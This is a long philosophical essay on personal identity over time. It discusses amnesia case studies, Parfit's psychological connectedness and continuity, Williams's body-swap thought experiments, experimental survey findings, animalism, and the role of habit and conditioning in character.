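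K.C. was willing to wait for money even though he could not picture himself spending it. He had the kind of concern for a future person that we normally have only for ourselves. On the simple memory criterion, the man who collected the money would not be K.C., so its defenders would have to say that K.C.'s patience rested on a mistake. It is easier to believe that a person can persist without episodic memory. K.C.'s case cannot show what persistence does require, because he kept his body, his damaged brain and much of his knowledge.

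### Memories that seem to be someone else's

In 2002 a car hit R.B., a 43-year-old electronics engineer, while he was riding his bicycle. He lost his memory of a few days around the accident but could recall much of his earlier life. The evidence about him comes mainly from interviews. According to Klein and Nichols, he could call up at will a scene of himself as a child with his family on a beach, and one of himself studying with friends in a lounge at MIT. Other people confirmed the events he recounted. He said that he was remembering "scenes, not facts", but that the scenes did not feel like his, and that the one on the beach was like "a photo of someone else's vacation".

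The problem affected only memories from before the accident, and R.B. felt that later ones were his own. When Klein asked about his character, he replied that he had "no identity problem". He was not even unhappy about having to learn to walk again, because he did not feel that he was the person who used to be able to walk. The feeling of ownership returned to one memory at a time, in no order he could see, and after about eight months he had it for all of them.

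Klein and Nichols infer that remembering normally combines two processes, one that supplies the scene and another that marks the experience as one's own. Reid held that nobody can remember an event without being convinced that they existed at the time. R.B. is a clear counterexample only if this conviction is a feeling, because he never doubted "intellectually" that the scenes came from his own life. He thought his certainty might have come from how well they fitted with everything that led up to the present.

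Even a philosopher who believes in the feeling of ownership counts R.B. as the only relatively clear case of someone losing it (*The experience of ownership in memory*, The Brains Blog, 2019). Rebecca Roache finds Klein and Nichols's account of his experience implausible. In *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states* (2016), Klein replied that readers need to consider the case in the context of current theory and research on memory.

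If R.B. described his recovery accurately, it counts against any theory on which someone is the person who did a past act only if that act now seems to be their own. Winkler's reading of Locke comes close to such a theory. R.B. said he might own one memory but not another connected to it. Suppose he owned the memory of arriving at the lounge one afternoon but not of opening a book there. On this theory he would be the student who arrived but not the student who opened the book, which is impossible because one student did both. Quasi-memory theories can avoid this problem if they require only that the past experience caused the memory in the right way, whatever the memory feels like.

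### Feeling like the same person

In *Sameness and the self*, Klein (2014) draws on cases like these to distinguish more generally between the feeling of being the same over time and the evidence someone might offer for it, such as memories, facts about one's life and knowledge of one's character. The feeling does not depend on comparing oneself with the past. When I wake up, I do not check my memories to find out whether I am still me. Klein thinks the feeling comes from being the subject of one's experiences, a subject that seems to stay the same while the experiences change.

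One of his examples is D.B., a 79-year-old man whose brain had been starved of oxygen after his heart stopped. D.B. could not recall anything he had ever done and no longer knew the year of his birth. Klein asked whether he felt he was the same person as before his heart attack. "Well not really," D.B. said, because of the trouble with his head. He added that if Klein meant to ask whether he had lived a long life, of course he had, and he hoped to keep at it. D.B. first took the question to be about what he was like, then about whether he had existed all along, and gave different answers.

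Klein's other main example is Zasetsky, a Russian soldier whose battle wound destroyed most of his memories of his life and left him unsure where the parts of his body were. He worked painfully to recover some ability to read and write. Klein argues that he could not have hoped for a better life unless he took himself to be someone who would live it.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a patient has this feeling. In their earlier paper, Klein and Nichols described D.B. as lacking a sense that he existed in the past. The two descriptions are compatible if the earlier one concerns only the sense of the past that memory provides, but much then depends on how one interprets a few remarks. Klein also concedes that he cannot conclusively answer the obvious objection that we may not notice the subject of experience changing because we never experience it at all.

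If Klein is right about the feeling, it would explain why people with severe amnesia still believe they have a past and a future, but it could not show whether they are correct. Within a second of coming into existence, an exact duplicate of D.B. would feel that he had lived a long life. Klein does not claim otherwise, since he leaves numerical identity aside. He does so because he thinks people are always changing and so cannot be strictly identical over time. That conclusion does not follow, since Leibniz's Law is compatible with change.

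### When a relative seems to be a different person

Families of people with dementia sometimes say that the person they knew has gone. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied which mental changes lead people to say this. They began in 2014 with hypothetical cases. Pacific Standard's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass* illustrates these with the question of whether a friend who turned nasty would still be the person one used to know. According to *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, the work included an online survey with a version of the brain transplant case, and participants treated moral traits as more central to identity than any other part of the mind.

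In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked relatives of patients with three diseases how far the patients still seemed to be themselves. Frontotemporal dementia often changes how people behave towards others, Alzheimer's disease is best known for damaging memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly attacks control of the muscles. The researchers used structural equation models, which estimate how strongly each change is related to an outcome after accounting for the others. Damage to moral capacities was the main factor in whether a patient seemed to be a different person, while amnesia had no measurable effect. Of the three diseases, frontotemporal dementia had the largest effect.

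In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, Strohminger says that depression, most other personality changes and the loss of everyday abilities don't make someone seem a different person either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who Are You?* points out that the pattern was not confined to diseases that mainly affect moral behaviour.

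These families may be noticing changes in empathy and moral judgment. The 2026 review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* finds that patients with the form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly affects behaviour show less empathy and tend to judge actions by their results. They often treat accidental harm as deliberate and consider failed attempts to hurt someone permissible. Amnesia need not change how someone treats other people, so a man who has forgotten his wedding may still be kind to his wife.

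The finding about amnesia doesn't show that memory is irrelevant to how relatives see a patient, because a survey can miss a small effect. There is also some doubt about the further result that family relations worsen in dementia mainly because relatives feel the patient is disappearing. The causation could run the other way, if people who no longer get on with a patient become more willing to say that he has changed beyond recognition.

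Even if we accept all the results, they may have no bearing on persistence. Suppose Nora's father develops frontotemporal dementia. He steals from shops and laughs at his wife when she falls. Nora says, "He's not my father any more," but she still drives over to see him on Sunday. His behaviour upsets her so much because he is her father. Her remark answers the characterization question, like her brother's remark about her own conversion. In experiments by Schwenkler and colleagues, people who were reluctant to say "same person" likewise still counted only one individual.

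*The moral self and moral duties* (2020) defends a stronger interpretation, based on a study of the moral duties that people think are owed to someone who has changed. It argues that similarity cannot explain all the earlier findings and that people's answers partly reflect beliefs about personal identity, though it acknowledges that the study's design cannot completely separate the two. Judgments about duties are also hard to interpret. Nora might feel that she owes her father less because she thinks he is literally someone else, or because he is cruel to her mother.

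The paper suggests a further experiment that would come closer to Locke's concerns. Suppose a man commits a crime and surgeons later transplant his brain into another body. Would people hold the patient less accountable if the operation had also destroyed his memories or his conscience? If they did, we would still need to ask them why, because people may want a lighter punishment for someone who has changed even if they have no doubt that he committed the crime.

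## Psychological connectedness and continuity

K.C. lost every memory of his past but still knew many facts about his life. Most psychological theories now count knowledge like this towards persistence, along with desires, intentions and traits of character. The vocabulary comes from Parfit, who defined two relations, as Tierney, Howard and colleagues explain in *How Many of Us are There?*:

- Psychological connectedness is the holding of direct links between mental states at two times. It comes in degrees.
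- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. It either holds or it doesn't.

A memory is directly linked to the experience it came from, and an intention to the act that carries it out, as when Nora decides in March to leave her job at a tax firm and hands in her notice in June. Parfit's list of such links also includes beliefs, desires and traits, which provide links by persisting. Christine Korsgaard later criticised the list for making persons too passive.

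According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal identity, a later being is psychologically connected with you as you are now if your current mental states largely caused hers, in the right way. Similarity between two minds is not enough. Nora and her brother both believe that the Thames runs through London, but neither belief caused the other.

This appeal to causation also solves the problem that dreamless sleep posed for the memory theory. While Nora is asleep, she still believes that her brother lives in Leeds because she believed it before she went to bed, and she will believe it when she wakes because she believed it while asleep. A great many such states connect the sleeper to the woman who went to bed and the woman who gets up, so Nora does not cease to exist in between. This answer works only for sleepers who still have beliefs and desires, so it would not help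 someone in a permanent vegetative state, who has no mental states to pass on.

### Counting the links

Parfit thought nobody could plausibly define exactly how much connectedness counts as strong. He suggested that connectedness is strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

Suppose Nora's mind always contains 1,000 states that can provide links. Over a year she loses a tenth of them, old and new alike, and acquires as many new ones. She loses less than one state a day, so nearly 1,000 links hold between any day and the next. If that number is normal, Parfit's figure is about 500, which we can treat as the cut-off for simplicity.

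From one birthday to the next, 900 links hold, which is well above the cut-off. But the original 1,000 states dwindle. After two years 810 remain, after six years 531, and after seven years

1,000 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 478.

Nora at 27 and Nora at 34 are therefore not strongly connected. They are still psychologically continuous, because Nora at each birthday is strongly connected to Nora at the next. Only about 80 links would hold between Nora at ten and Nora at 34, but they are also continuous, because a chain of strong connections joins them.

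Identity over time cannot consist in strong connectedness because, unlike identity, strong connectedness is not transitive. Continuity is transitive, for the same reason that chains of memories are. Parfit nevertheless thought connectedness was the more important of the two relations.

The cut-off has some odd results. Nora would survive an illness that destroyed 499 of her states overnight, but losing 501 would break the chain and she would cease to exist, even though she loses more than that every seven years without harm. It is also unclear whether believing that Leeds is north of London and believing that London is south of Leeds count as one state or two. K.C. kept his language and much of his factual knowledge, but nobody can say whether this amounted to half of what people normally keep overnight. Parfit could accept these results because he thought that in some cases there is no further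 fact about whether a person has survived. They are harder to accept for anyone who thinks that survival must be all or nothing.

### The right kind of cause

Philosophers disagree about which causes are "of the right sort". Nearly all psychological theorists accept the cause at work in a brain transplant. In Shoemaker's standard case, which *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* retells, surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's skull. The patient who wakes up, Brownson, has Robinson's body but, because he has Brown's brain, he has Brown's memories and character. Most philosophers have found it hard to deny that Brownson is Brown. We can survive getting a new heart or new lungs, and Parfit regards getting a whole new body as the limiting case.

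Suppose instead that surgeons leave both brains where they are and copy the contents of Brown's brain onto Robinson's, erasing the previous contents of both. The patient with Robinson's brain now thinks he is Brown, and his mental states depend causally on Brown's. According to the encyclopedia, Shoemaker would count this as a way for Brown to move from one body to another, but Peter Unger would not.

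A less extreme case favours Shoemaker. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) imagines surgeons who extract the information from a man's brain, store it in a device while they repair or even renew the brain, and then put the information back. He thinks it would be an exaggeration to insist that the man could not possibly have his old memories. We say that someone has relearned something, rather than remembered it, when the information is new input, and the stored information is not new in that sense. If memories can survive being stored in a device, it is not obvious why they must go back into the same head.

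Parfit distinguished three positions on what can cause the links: only their normal cause, any reliable cause, or any cause. He compared the question to whether someone with artificial eyes really sees. Even if we reserve the word "see" for people with natural eyes, he argued, what the patient has is just as good. Unger's side can reply that the comparison assumes the patient is the same person before and after, which is in dispute when the information goes into another brain. A brain is also a single object that we could follow across the operating theatre, whereas surgeons could copy a recording into any number of heads, and each resulting person would have an equal claim to be Brown.

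### One procedure described in two ways

Williams uses a machine of this kind to show that our reactions to such cases may depend on how the cases are described. Two people, A and B, enter the machine, which transfers the information in each brain to the other. Beforehand, the experimenter announces that one of the people who come out will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. A and B must each say, on purely selfish grounds, who should get which.

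Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person in B's body, and B asks for it to go to the person in A's. The experimenter says nothing, runs the machine, and then tortures the person in B's body. That person remembers being A, and complains that he chose otherwise to avoid this. The person in A's body, who remembers being B, is delighted that he got what he chose. Williams varies the choices, then supposes that A had hoped the machine would rid him of his anxiety. The person in B's body says he still has the anxiety, and the person in A's body says he never had it. These cases suggest that A and B have swapped bodies, and that they should identify themselves with their memories and character.

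Williams then describes what the machine does to A in a way that makes it seem like a different case. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning and everything else, and will have a different set of apparent memories. These will match the past of another living person, because he will copy them from that person's brain. Williams thinks you should still fear the torture, and that you should now dread the change to your memories as well.

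Some fears depend on the character one expects to have. If you are terrified of heights but learn that you will lose this fear before you are on a mountain, you no longer have the same reason to be afraid. Williams chose physical pain because it depends so little on character or belief. His principle is that no psychological state rules out your feeling pain in the future, except states such as unconsciousness in which nobody could feel it.

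Someone might object that the second description leaves out B's body, which is where A will be. Williams answers with a series of operations, each followed by torture for the person in A's body:

1. The operation gives A total amnesia.
2. It also changes his character.
3. It changes his character and gives him false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
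5. The operation copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. It also copies A's character and memories into B.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the first case, and Williams cannot find a step at which that reason disappears. The fifth and sixth cases differ only in what happens to B's body and brain, so if the person in A's body is not A in the sixth case, he is not A in the fifth either. A would then not exist in the fifth case, and we would have to say at which earlier step he ceased to exist.

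Williams thinks that calling some of these cases borderline may satisfy an observer but is useless to A. If you know that one of five people, including you, will be hurt, you can fear that it will be you and hope that it won't. If there is no fact about whether the victim will be you, you can neither expect the pain nor rule it out, and you cannot expect a pain that is partly yours. He thinks it is even worse to say that we may decide the question by convention, as lawyers decide who owns property that has gone through strange changes, since A's fear should not go away just because other people have found a reason to call someone else "A".

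Williams ends by tentatively advising A to pass the pain to the person in B's body, though he admits this would be risky. He also notes that the third-person description favoured the mental view and the first-person description favoured the bodily view, the opposite of what many people would have expected. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, focuses on this contrast.

Defenders of continuity have a reasonable answer to the series. Amnesia alone leaves many of A's beliefs, desires and traits in place, as it did K.C.'s, so A can survive the first case. Each later step looks harmless because it removes only some of the psychological links, but by the fourth case very few may be left. Parfit described a similar series for the body, in which surgeons replace more and more of someone's cells with exact duplicates. If small steps show that a person can survive without their psychology,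 they seem to show equally well that a person can survive without their original body. This answer still requires a range of cases in which there is no fact about whether A will feel the pain, and Parfit does not tell A how to feel about them. But A's ability to imagine the pain from the inside is poor evidence that A will feel it, because people can also imagine being wounded at Austerlitz from the inside.

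### What people say about Williams's cases

Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity*, tested whether people react as Williams expected. They first asked participants what is required for a future person to be the same person as you. According to Tierney and colleagues, over 70 per cent mentioned psychological factors such as memory or personality. Over 80 per cent then rejected the statement that a future person could be them without having any of their memories.

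Nichols and Bruno also repeated an experiment by Blok, Newman and Rips. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I* describes the experiment, in which participants consider a case where surgeons transplant Jim's brain and say whether the recipient is "still Jim". *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports that, on a scale from 0 to 9, the mean was 5.95 when Jim's memories and other mental characteristics survived the operation and 4.09 when they did not. The difference was statistically significant, but neither mean is far from the middle of the scale.

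To test Williams's second description, Nichols and Bruno asked people to imagine surgery that would permanently eliminate their thoughts, memories and personality traits, after which the doctors would have to give a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain". The pattern was the same whether the stories were in the first person or the third, so Williams's contrast between the two does not explain it. When Nichols and Bruno asked people directly which kind of continuity was more important for survival, more chose psychological continuity, but the split did not differ significantly from 50/50. They took their results as some support for psychological theories.

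That support is weaker than it looks. Between a third and nearly half of the philosophy students who took a comprehension check on the injection stories failed it, although excluding them did not change the pattern of answers. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports two larger studies, with 733 and 1,109 participants after about half of those who began were excluded. In every version, most participants said that they would survive or would feel the pain. This was true even when a brain transplant preserved none of their memories, beliefs or values, though the majority was smaller than when it preserved them all. Telling participants that no stream of consciousness connected the patient before and after made no detectable difference. The paper suggests that people may have a very minimal idea of survival, such as the persistence of a featureless soul.

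A simpler explanation may be that people would ask "Do you survive the procedure?" about any dangerous operation, and a patient who is alive afterwards has survived it in the ordinary sense. Conversely, people may deny that someone is "still Jim" even when they regard him as the same individual. *Folk concepts of person and identity*, a reply to Nichols and Bruno, doubts that such experiments can adequately separate judgments of numerical identity from judgments of qualitative identity. It also reports evidence that people do not consider psychological continuity necessary for identity.

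Tierney and colleagues conclude that people use two criteria. They cite experiments in which some participants read that a person's core identity changes radically around graduation, while others read that it stays much the same. Those who read about change were less willing to wait for a larger sum of money. In a further study of 182 people, those who read about change also thought they deserved less punishment for cheating in an exam a year earlier, but not for cheating a week earlier. But when 132 people imagined having a root canal in a week or a year, what they had read had no significant effect on how anxious they felt. This last result does not favour the bodily view, because psychological theorists would also expect a graduate to dread the appointment. Even if her character will change a good deal in a year, she is still psychologically continuous with the patient in the dentist's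 chair.

### Too many thinkers

Animalists, who think that we are organisms, have an argument that does not rely on anyone's reactions to a strange operation. The organism sitting in Nora's chair began as an embryo with no mental states, so it can persist without psychological continuity. If surgeons moved its brain into another body, it would apparently stay behind with an empty head, much as it would stay behind if they moved its liver. The encyclopedia sets out the resulting objection to psychological theories, which runs roughly as follows:

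1. The human organism in Nora's chair is conscious and intelligent.
2. Nora is conscious and intelligent too.
3. If psychological theories are true, Nora would go with her brain in a transplant.
4. The organism would not go with its brain.
5. By Leibniz's Law, if psychological theories are true, Nora is not the organism.
6. So if psychological theories are true, at least two beings are thinking in Nora's chair.

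Two more problems follow. The organism can reason and reflect just as Nora can, so by Locke's definition it is a person. Some people would then persist without psychological continuity, which contradicts the theory. Nora also seems unable to know which of the two she is, because the organism would share any reason she has for thinking that she is not the organism.

Animalists avoid all this by saying that Nora is the organism. They must also say that she would stay behind in a brain transplant while somebody else woke up with her memories. The encyclopedia reports Paul Snowdon's attempt to make this easier to accept. Suppose Nora has a fatal tumour, and the only cure is to replace her brain with a donated one, which would destroy her memories, plans and preferences. It is not obvious that this would end her existence, though her losses would be terrible. If she might survive, it is not obvious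 that the patient would be the donor. Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, argues that in a scientifically realistic brain transplant the person and the animal would never be separated, provided we accept that the persisting animal must be at least minimally sentient.

A brain kept alive in a vat is more awkward for animalists. With the right stimulation it would presumably think, and there would be a person in the vat, but most animalists deny that the brain would be an animal. *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons*, following Mark Johnston, explains that they then seem to have to say that cutting away a torso created a thinker or made an unconscious thing conscious. Otherwise the thinker was already inside the animal, and animalists also face the problem of too many thinkers. Madden, in *Personal Identity and the Self*, discusses the related "thinking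 parts" problem, which arises because an animal's brain or head seems as able to think as the whole animal.

### Four ways to answer the objection

The most common answer denies the first premise and holds that human organisms do not think. Shoemaker defended this view, arguing that organisms have the wrong persistence conditions for mental states. This is hard to believe of a healthy organism with a working brain. It may also imply that no organism thinks, and that each of us is in the same place as an unconscious thing with the same physical structure and behaviour. If surgeons transplanted the brain of a dog, Fido, most people would say that Fido went with it, and Shoemaker agreed. If so, there is a biological organism in Fido's basket that is not Fido. It breathes and runs as he does, and it is hard to see why its fate in a transplant should prevent it from feeling hungry now.

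Harold Noonan accepts that the organism thinks but holds that "I" refers only to persons, and that persons must persist by psychological continuity. When the organism in Nora's chair thinks "I am a person", it is thinking about Nora, and the thought is true. Nora can therefore know that she is not the animal, because she is whatever her "I" refers to. The drawback is that a being with all of Nora's intelligence does not count as a person and cannot think about itself in the first person. *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* defends this result by arguing that no word's meaning can guarantee that its user refers to himself. Animalists can still ask why "I" should refer to the being that would leave with the brain rather than the one that would stay, and the theory seems to assume what it needs to show.

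Noonan's proposal still implies that there are two thinkers, Nora and the organism, but the same paper argues that this is harmless. A clay statue and the lump of clay in it are two things, since the lump existed first, but nobody expects them to weigh twice as much as one. Nora and the organism likewise share their matter, and so they share their thoughts. A philosopher who already accepts that the statue and the lump are two things has little reason to object to saying that two beings have Nora's toothache, even though it sounds odd.

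It is hard to stop at two, however, especially for those who think that people consist of person stages. Nora's present stage belongs to a series joined by psychological continuity, which covers most of her life. It also belongs to series in which every stage is strongly connected to every other, none of which would last as long as seven years on the figures used earlier. Each series would be thinking her present thoughts. According to the encyclopedia, it may then be indeterminate which series "I" refers to, and therefore when Nora began and what she could survive.

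"New animalists" look for a view between animalism and psychological theories by denying the fourth premise. They say that a transplant would reduce Nora's organism to a brain, move it across the room, and give it new parts. On this view, Nora is an organism that goes where her brain goes. But the view also implies that an organism can survive as a single organ, and that the breathing body left on the table is no longer the organism it was.

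*The Hybrid Account of Personal Persistence* holds that a person persists if and only if there is biological or psychological continuity. It defines a person as something capable of first-person thought at some time, though not necessarily at every time. A person could therefore have been a foetus, could survive in a permanent coma, and could move to another body if their psychology did.

The account, as the paper roughly states it, has the problem Reid found in Locke's. Nora is biologically continuous with a foetus, and after a transfer she would be psychologically continuous with a patient in another body. Since identity is transitive, the foetus would be the patient, but neither kind of continuity connects them directly. Allowing chains that mix the two kinds of link would solve this.

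If Nora lives an ordinary life, then on this account she begins and ends when her organism does. Lewis holds that things that share all their matter for as long as they exist are one thing. Someone who agrees can say that Nora is the organism and that only one thinker is in her chair. But suppose that surgeons transfer her psychology to another body and keep the old one alive in a coma. The patient in the coma is biologically continuous with Nora, and the patient who wakes up is psychologically continuous with her. They cannot both be her if there was only one Nora, so the paper accepts that two people were in her chair all along.

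## Habit and conditioning

Parfit's list of psychological links includes traits of character, which can last decades after a person has forgotten how she acquired them. Many of these traits are habits or grew out of habits. Before her conversion, Nora poured a glass of wine whenever she got home from work and answered every compliment with a joke. She did not decide to do these things each time and could not have said when the habits began. Some philosophers and psychologists have thought that a person consists largely of dispositions like these.

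### What a habit is

A habit is a pattern of action, thought or feeling that someone acquires by repetition and that familiar circumstances trigger. Matthews (2017), in *The Significance of Habit*, starts from clear examples, such as biting one's nails, saying "please" and taking the same route every day, and draws five features from them:

- Social life shapes our habits, if only by supplying the practices that we make habitual.
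- We acquire them through repetition.
- Acquiring them changes the body or brain, which makes them hard to alter or lose.
- Something in our surroundings sets them off.
- They run automatically, but we can intervene.

Matthews's five features describe the standard case of habit, and a disposition with fewer of them is a habit only in a looser sense. The social feature is the most doubtful, since Robinson Crusoe could presumably form new habits alone on his island. Matthews answers that Crusoe would rely on what he had learned in society, but admits that this risks making the condition trivial. He argues more convincingly that habits need triggers. Suppose someone tries to form the habit of silently reciting a nursery rhyme at random moments. If she decides each time to recite it, she is acting intentionally and not from habit, and it is hard to see how the recitation could become automatic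 with nothing to set it off.

Unlike habits, reflexes are unlearned, and we have little control over them. When a doctor taps the tendon below Nora's knee, her leg kicks, no matter what she has practised.

Skills are closer to habits, and Matthews counts them among his examples, since a golf swing or a piano scale consists largely of movements that have become automatic. But a person can have a skill without being in the habit of using it. Nora can swim, although she has not been in a pool for ten years and nothing in her daily life prompts her to swim. A person may even have a skill without having practised it. Matthews mentions Pip Taylor, a 49-year-old woman from Liverpool who apparently became good at drawing after an accident in 2012 bruised her brain. He points out that good habits could not explain her first good drawing.

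Character traits such as honesty are usually broader than habits. An honest person returns a lost wallet, admits a mistake and declines to flatter, and these acts share no single cue or movement. Habits may still produce such traits. Aristotle thought that we become virtuous by repeatedly acting well, much as people become good builders by building well. Matthews treats shyness as a borderline case because it seems to develop gradually rather than through learning and repetition.

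Habits are not always easy to count. A man who brushes his teeth after every meal, always rinsing first and starting at the upper right, might have one habit or three. Matthews says he has one, with the meal as its trigger and the rinsing as a part, though he allows us to say that the man is also in the habit of rinsing first. Counting habits to measure how much of a person has lasted therefore raises the same problem as counting beliefs.

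### Conditioning

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conditioning. In classical conditioning, a person or animal learns to respond to one stimulus because it has repeatedly come with another. If a bell rings before every dinner, the bell alone will eventually make the diners' mouths water. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an action make it more or less likely to be repeated. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press the lever more often.

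B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who did most to develop the theory of operant conditioning, describes a case in which two people condition each other, though neither needs to understand what is happening. A baby cries and his mother comes. Her attention rewards the crying, so he learns to cry for her. The crying stops when she arrives, and the relief rewards her for coming.

People also use the word "conditioning" more loosely for the effects of upbringing and culture. Skinner thought these worked in much the same way, because a group calls some behaviour good and some bad, and rewards or punishes it accordingly. If Nora's parents praised her only when she came top of the class, her ambition may be conditioned in this sense.

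Conditioning is a process that can produce habits, but some of its results are not habits by Matthews's standard. A bite can leave a child afraid of dogs without any repetition, and the diners can't stop their mouths watering by choice.

### A past that nobody remembers

Habit and conditioning allow the past to shape people who do not remember it. In *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman discusses people who lived through the Depression of the 1930s and still save pieces of string long after becoming financially comfortable. She finds it conceivable that such a person could forget every episode of those years and remain just as thrifty. Altshuler's *Teleology, Narrative, and Death* (2015) pairs her example with Galen Strawson's remark that musicians' past practice can shape their playing without any explicit memory of it.

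The amnesia in Schechtman's example is possible, as K.C.'s accident showed. The habit's survival is easy to explain if habits depend on changes to the nervous system. The nineteenth-century physiologist William Carpenter thought what we learn by heart as children leaves traces in the growing brain. He believed these traces last for life, like a scar, "even though the conscious memory of it may have completely faded out".

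Reid's general, who has forgotten being flogged as a boy, might still stiffen at the sight of a cane. The simple memory criterion leaves out this connection between the general and the boy. One advantage of psychological continuity theories is that they can include it, because the boy's fear has persisted.

However, an event can shape someone who wasn't there. Suppose the thrifty man brings up a daughter who also saves string. The Depression caused her habit too, through him, but she was born in 1950. To exclude her, a theory has to require that the habit continued in one person, or that it was caused more directly than through upbringing. Altshuler suspects that in cases like Schechtman's the past matters mainly because it caused an ability or trait that the person now has. If so, we can learn a good deal about what the man is like from his thrift, but we could learn just as much about his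 daughter from hers.

### James on the formation of character

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James calls living creatures "bundles of habits". He traces habit to plasticity, the capacity of a structure to yield to outside influences, but only gradually. A sheet of paper that has been creased folds more easily along the same line. James supposes that nerve currents similarly leave paths in the brain, and that each passage along a path makes the next one easier. He admits that his account of how a new path first forms is extremely vague.

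According to William James, a beginner learning a scale has to check each movement and choose the next. After enough practice, the feeling of each movement sets off the next one, and the player only has to decide to start. A habitual sequence can also begin without any decision. When James returned to Paris after ten years, he was deep in thought in the street where he had once gone to school, and next noticed his surroundings on the stairs of the house, many streets away, where he had lived at the time.

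James believed that a person's whole character forms through habit. By twenty-five, he wrote, a young doctor or salesman has the manner and prejudices of the trade, and by thirty most people's character has "set like plaster". He called habit the "fly-wheel of society" because he thought it kept miners in the mine and protected the rich from uprisings of the poor. He offered these as observations, without measurements, and they partly reflect his comfortable social position.

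Nora, who changed at thirty-four, would be an exception. But James also gives advice on how to change, some of it borrowed from the philosopher Alexander Bain, and she unknowingly followed most of it. He recommends beginning decisively, making commitments incompatible with the old way of life, taking a public pledge if possible, and allowing no lapses until the new habit is secure. Nora joined a community in which few people drink and left a firm where most evenings ended in a bar.

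A change of surroundings can also end habits that seem very strong. Matthews cites research showing that about 95 per cent of American servicemen addicted to heroin in Vietnam quickly gave it up after coming home, which he attributes to new goals and the company of family and friends. Most soldiers in Vietnam were well under thirty, so the figure is consistent with James's claim that character is set by that age. The figure also doesn't show whether heroin had been part of who the men were.

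### Klea the cyclist

The philosopher Nils-Frederic Wagner tries to identify which habits help make someone the person they are. His example is Klea, who sees the Giro d'Italia on television at fourteen and persuades her parents to buy her a road bike. At first she rides three times a week. The movements become automatic, her muscles grow, and she starts to enjoy letting her mind wander as she rides. Later she joins a club, races, and plans her training months ahead. By then both she and other people think of her as a cyclist.

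Wagner calls habits like Klea's "identity-shaping" and gives them six features, which he regards as provisional:

1. The habit contributes to how she describes herself, or plays a distinctive part in her life.
2. It affects how she sees the world. Klea looks at a road and sees a possible ride.
3. It is a voluntary expression of what she cares about, so that she tries to manage it, whether by keeping it up or by getting rid of it.
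4. It involves a commitment that she would not easily abandon, and she keeps to it for a long time.
5. She can give reasons for it and say how it fits into her life.
6. It changes her body and brain for at least as long as she keeps it up.

He connects these habits with what he calls narrative agency, the capacity to organise one's life around long-term plans within a larger story. Klea may pay no attention to her legs while riding, but she knows she is a cyclist and arranges her weeks around cycling. Roversi's *Telling habits* similarly uses John Dewey's work on habit to argue that this kind of agency depends on the body and on social life.

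Wagner concedes that such habits answer only the characterization question and cannot supply a criterion of persistence. A criterion has to hold in every possible case, and psychological theories allow a person to change bodies, as Locke's prince does when he wakes up in the cobbler's body. Klea's habit depends on the body she has trained. Suppose surgeons put her brain into the body of someone who has never ridden a bicycle. According to most psychological theories, Klea would wake up in that body. She would want to ride, but her new legs and lungs would not be fit enough, and her habit would not have survived in anything like its old form.

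The argument works better for some habits than for others. If Klea also habitually worries at night or finishes other people's sentences, she would probably take these habits with her, because they need no special muscles. Wagner himself counts patterns of thought among habits.

Habits that can move between bodies raise a different problem, which Matthews illustrates with Rachel, an artificial human in the film *Blade Runner*. Rachel can play the piano because her makers gave her a real person's memories. Matthews says that she has only "quasi-habits", which require that somebody practised, but not necessarily her. Shoemaker defined quasi-memory in the same way, with the same consequences. Having the habit does not make Rachel the woman who took the lessons, and a thousand copies of Rachel could all play equally well.

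### Continuity of habit

One could still propose that a person persists as long as her habits do, or as long as overlapping chains of habits connect her to earlier times. This proposal is compatible with two people sharing a habit. Nora and her brother both bite their nails, but only Nora's habit today continues the one she had yesterday.

Losing every habit is a more serious test of whether a person's persistence depends on habit. The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley, whom James quotes, observed that if actions never became easier with repetition, a man might take all day to dress and undress. Suppose that Nora wakes up without any habits. She remembers her life, holds the same beliefs and loves the same people, but she has to work out how to do up each button. No habit connects her to the woman who went to bed, yet she would be right to think that something terrible had happened to her, and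 so she is still the same person. Continuity of habit is therefore not necessary for persistence. A theorist could say that habit is one kind of psychological link among many, but that is already Parfit's view, and it gives habit no special role.

Habits work much better as answers to the characterization question. Cycling can be central to who Klea is even though thousands of other people also cycle.

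### Unwanted habits

Many habits are unwanted. After her conversion, Nora still makes jokes at other people's expense, and she winces when she hears herself do it. *Habits, Identification and Forms of Life* maintains that habits are the only actions that imply identification and that they therefore give us our identity. If identifying with a habit means approving of it, Nora is a counterexample, since the jokes are typical of her and she hates them. The claim is more plausible if identifying with a habit means only that it is recognisably hers, but then we learn little from it about what she stands for.

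Wagner includes unwanted habits that a person tries to remove. These fit poorly with his third feature, because Nora's jokes do not express what she cares about, although her efforts to stop making them do. Habits she has never noticed are even harder to include. Suppose she interrupts people. She does not try to manage this and could give no reasons for it, but it may be the first thing a colleague would mention in describing her. Wagner accepts that people pick up some habits unconsciously, such as punctuality, and that these also contribute to who they are. But his six features apply only to actively acquired habits, so they cover only part of what habit contributes to character.

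We may still have to answer for an unwanted habit. Matthews thinks that "force of habit" can lessen the blame for an action because the action was automatic. But he also thinks a habit we have cultivated is our own in a way that a single act is not, since we built it up through many earlier acts. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, treats acting from habit as an exception to the common view that practical freedom is the capacity to act on our judgement of what would be best. Nora's jokes seem to be an example, since she judges that she should keep quiet and makes the joke anyway, though nobody has forced her to.

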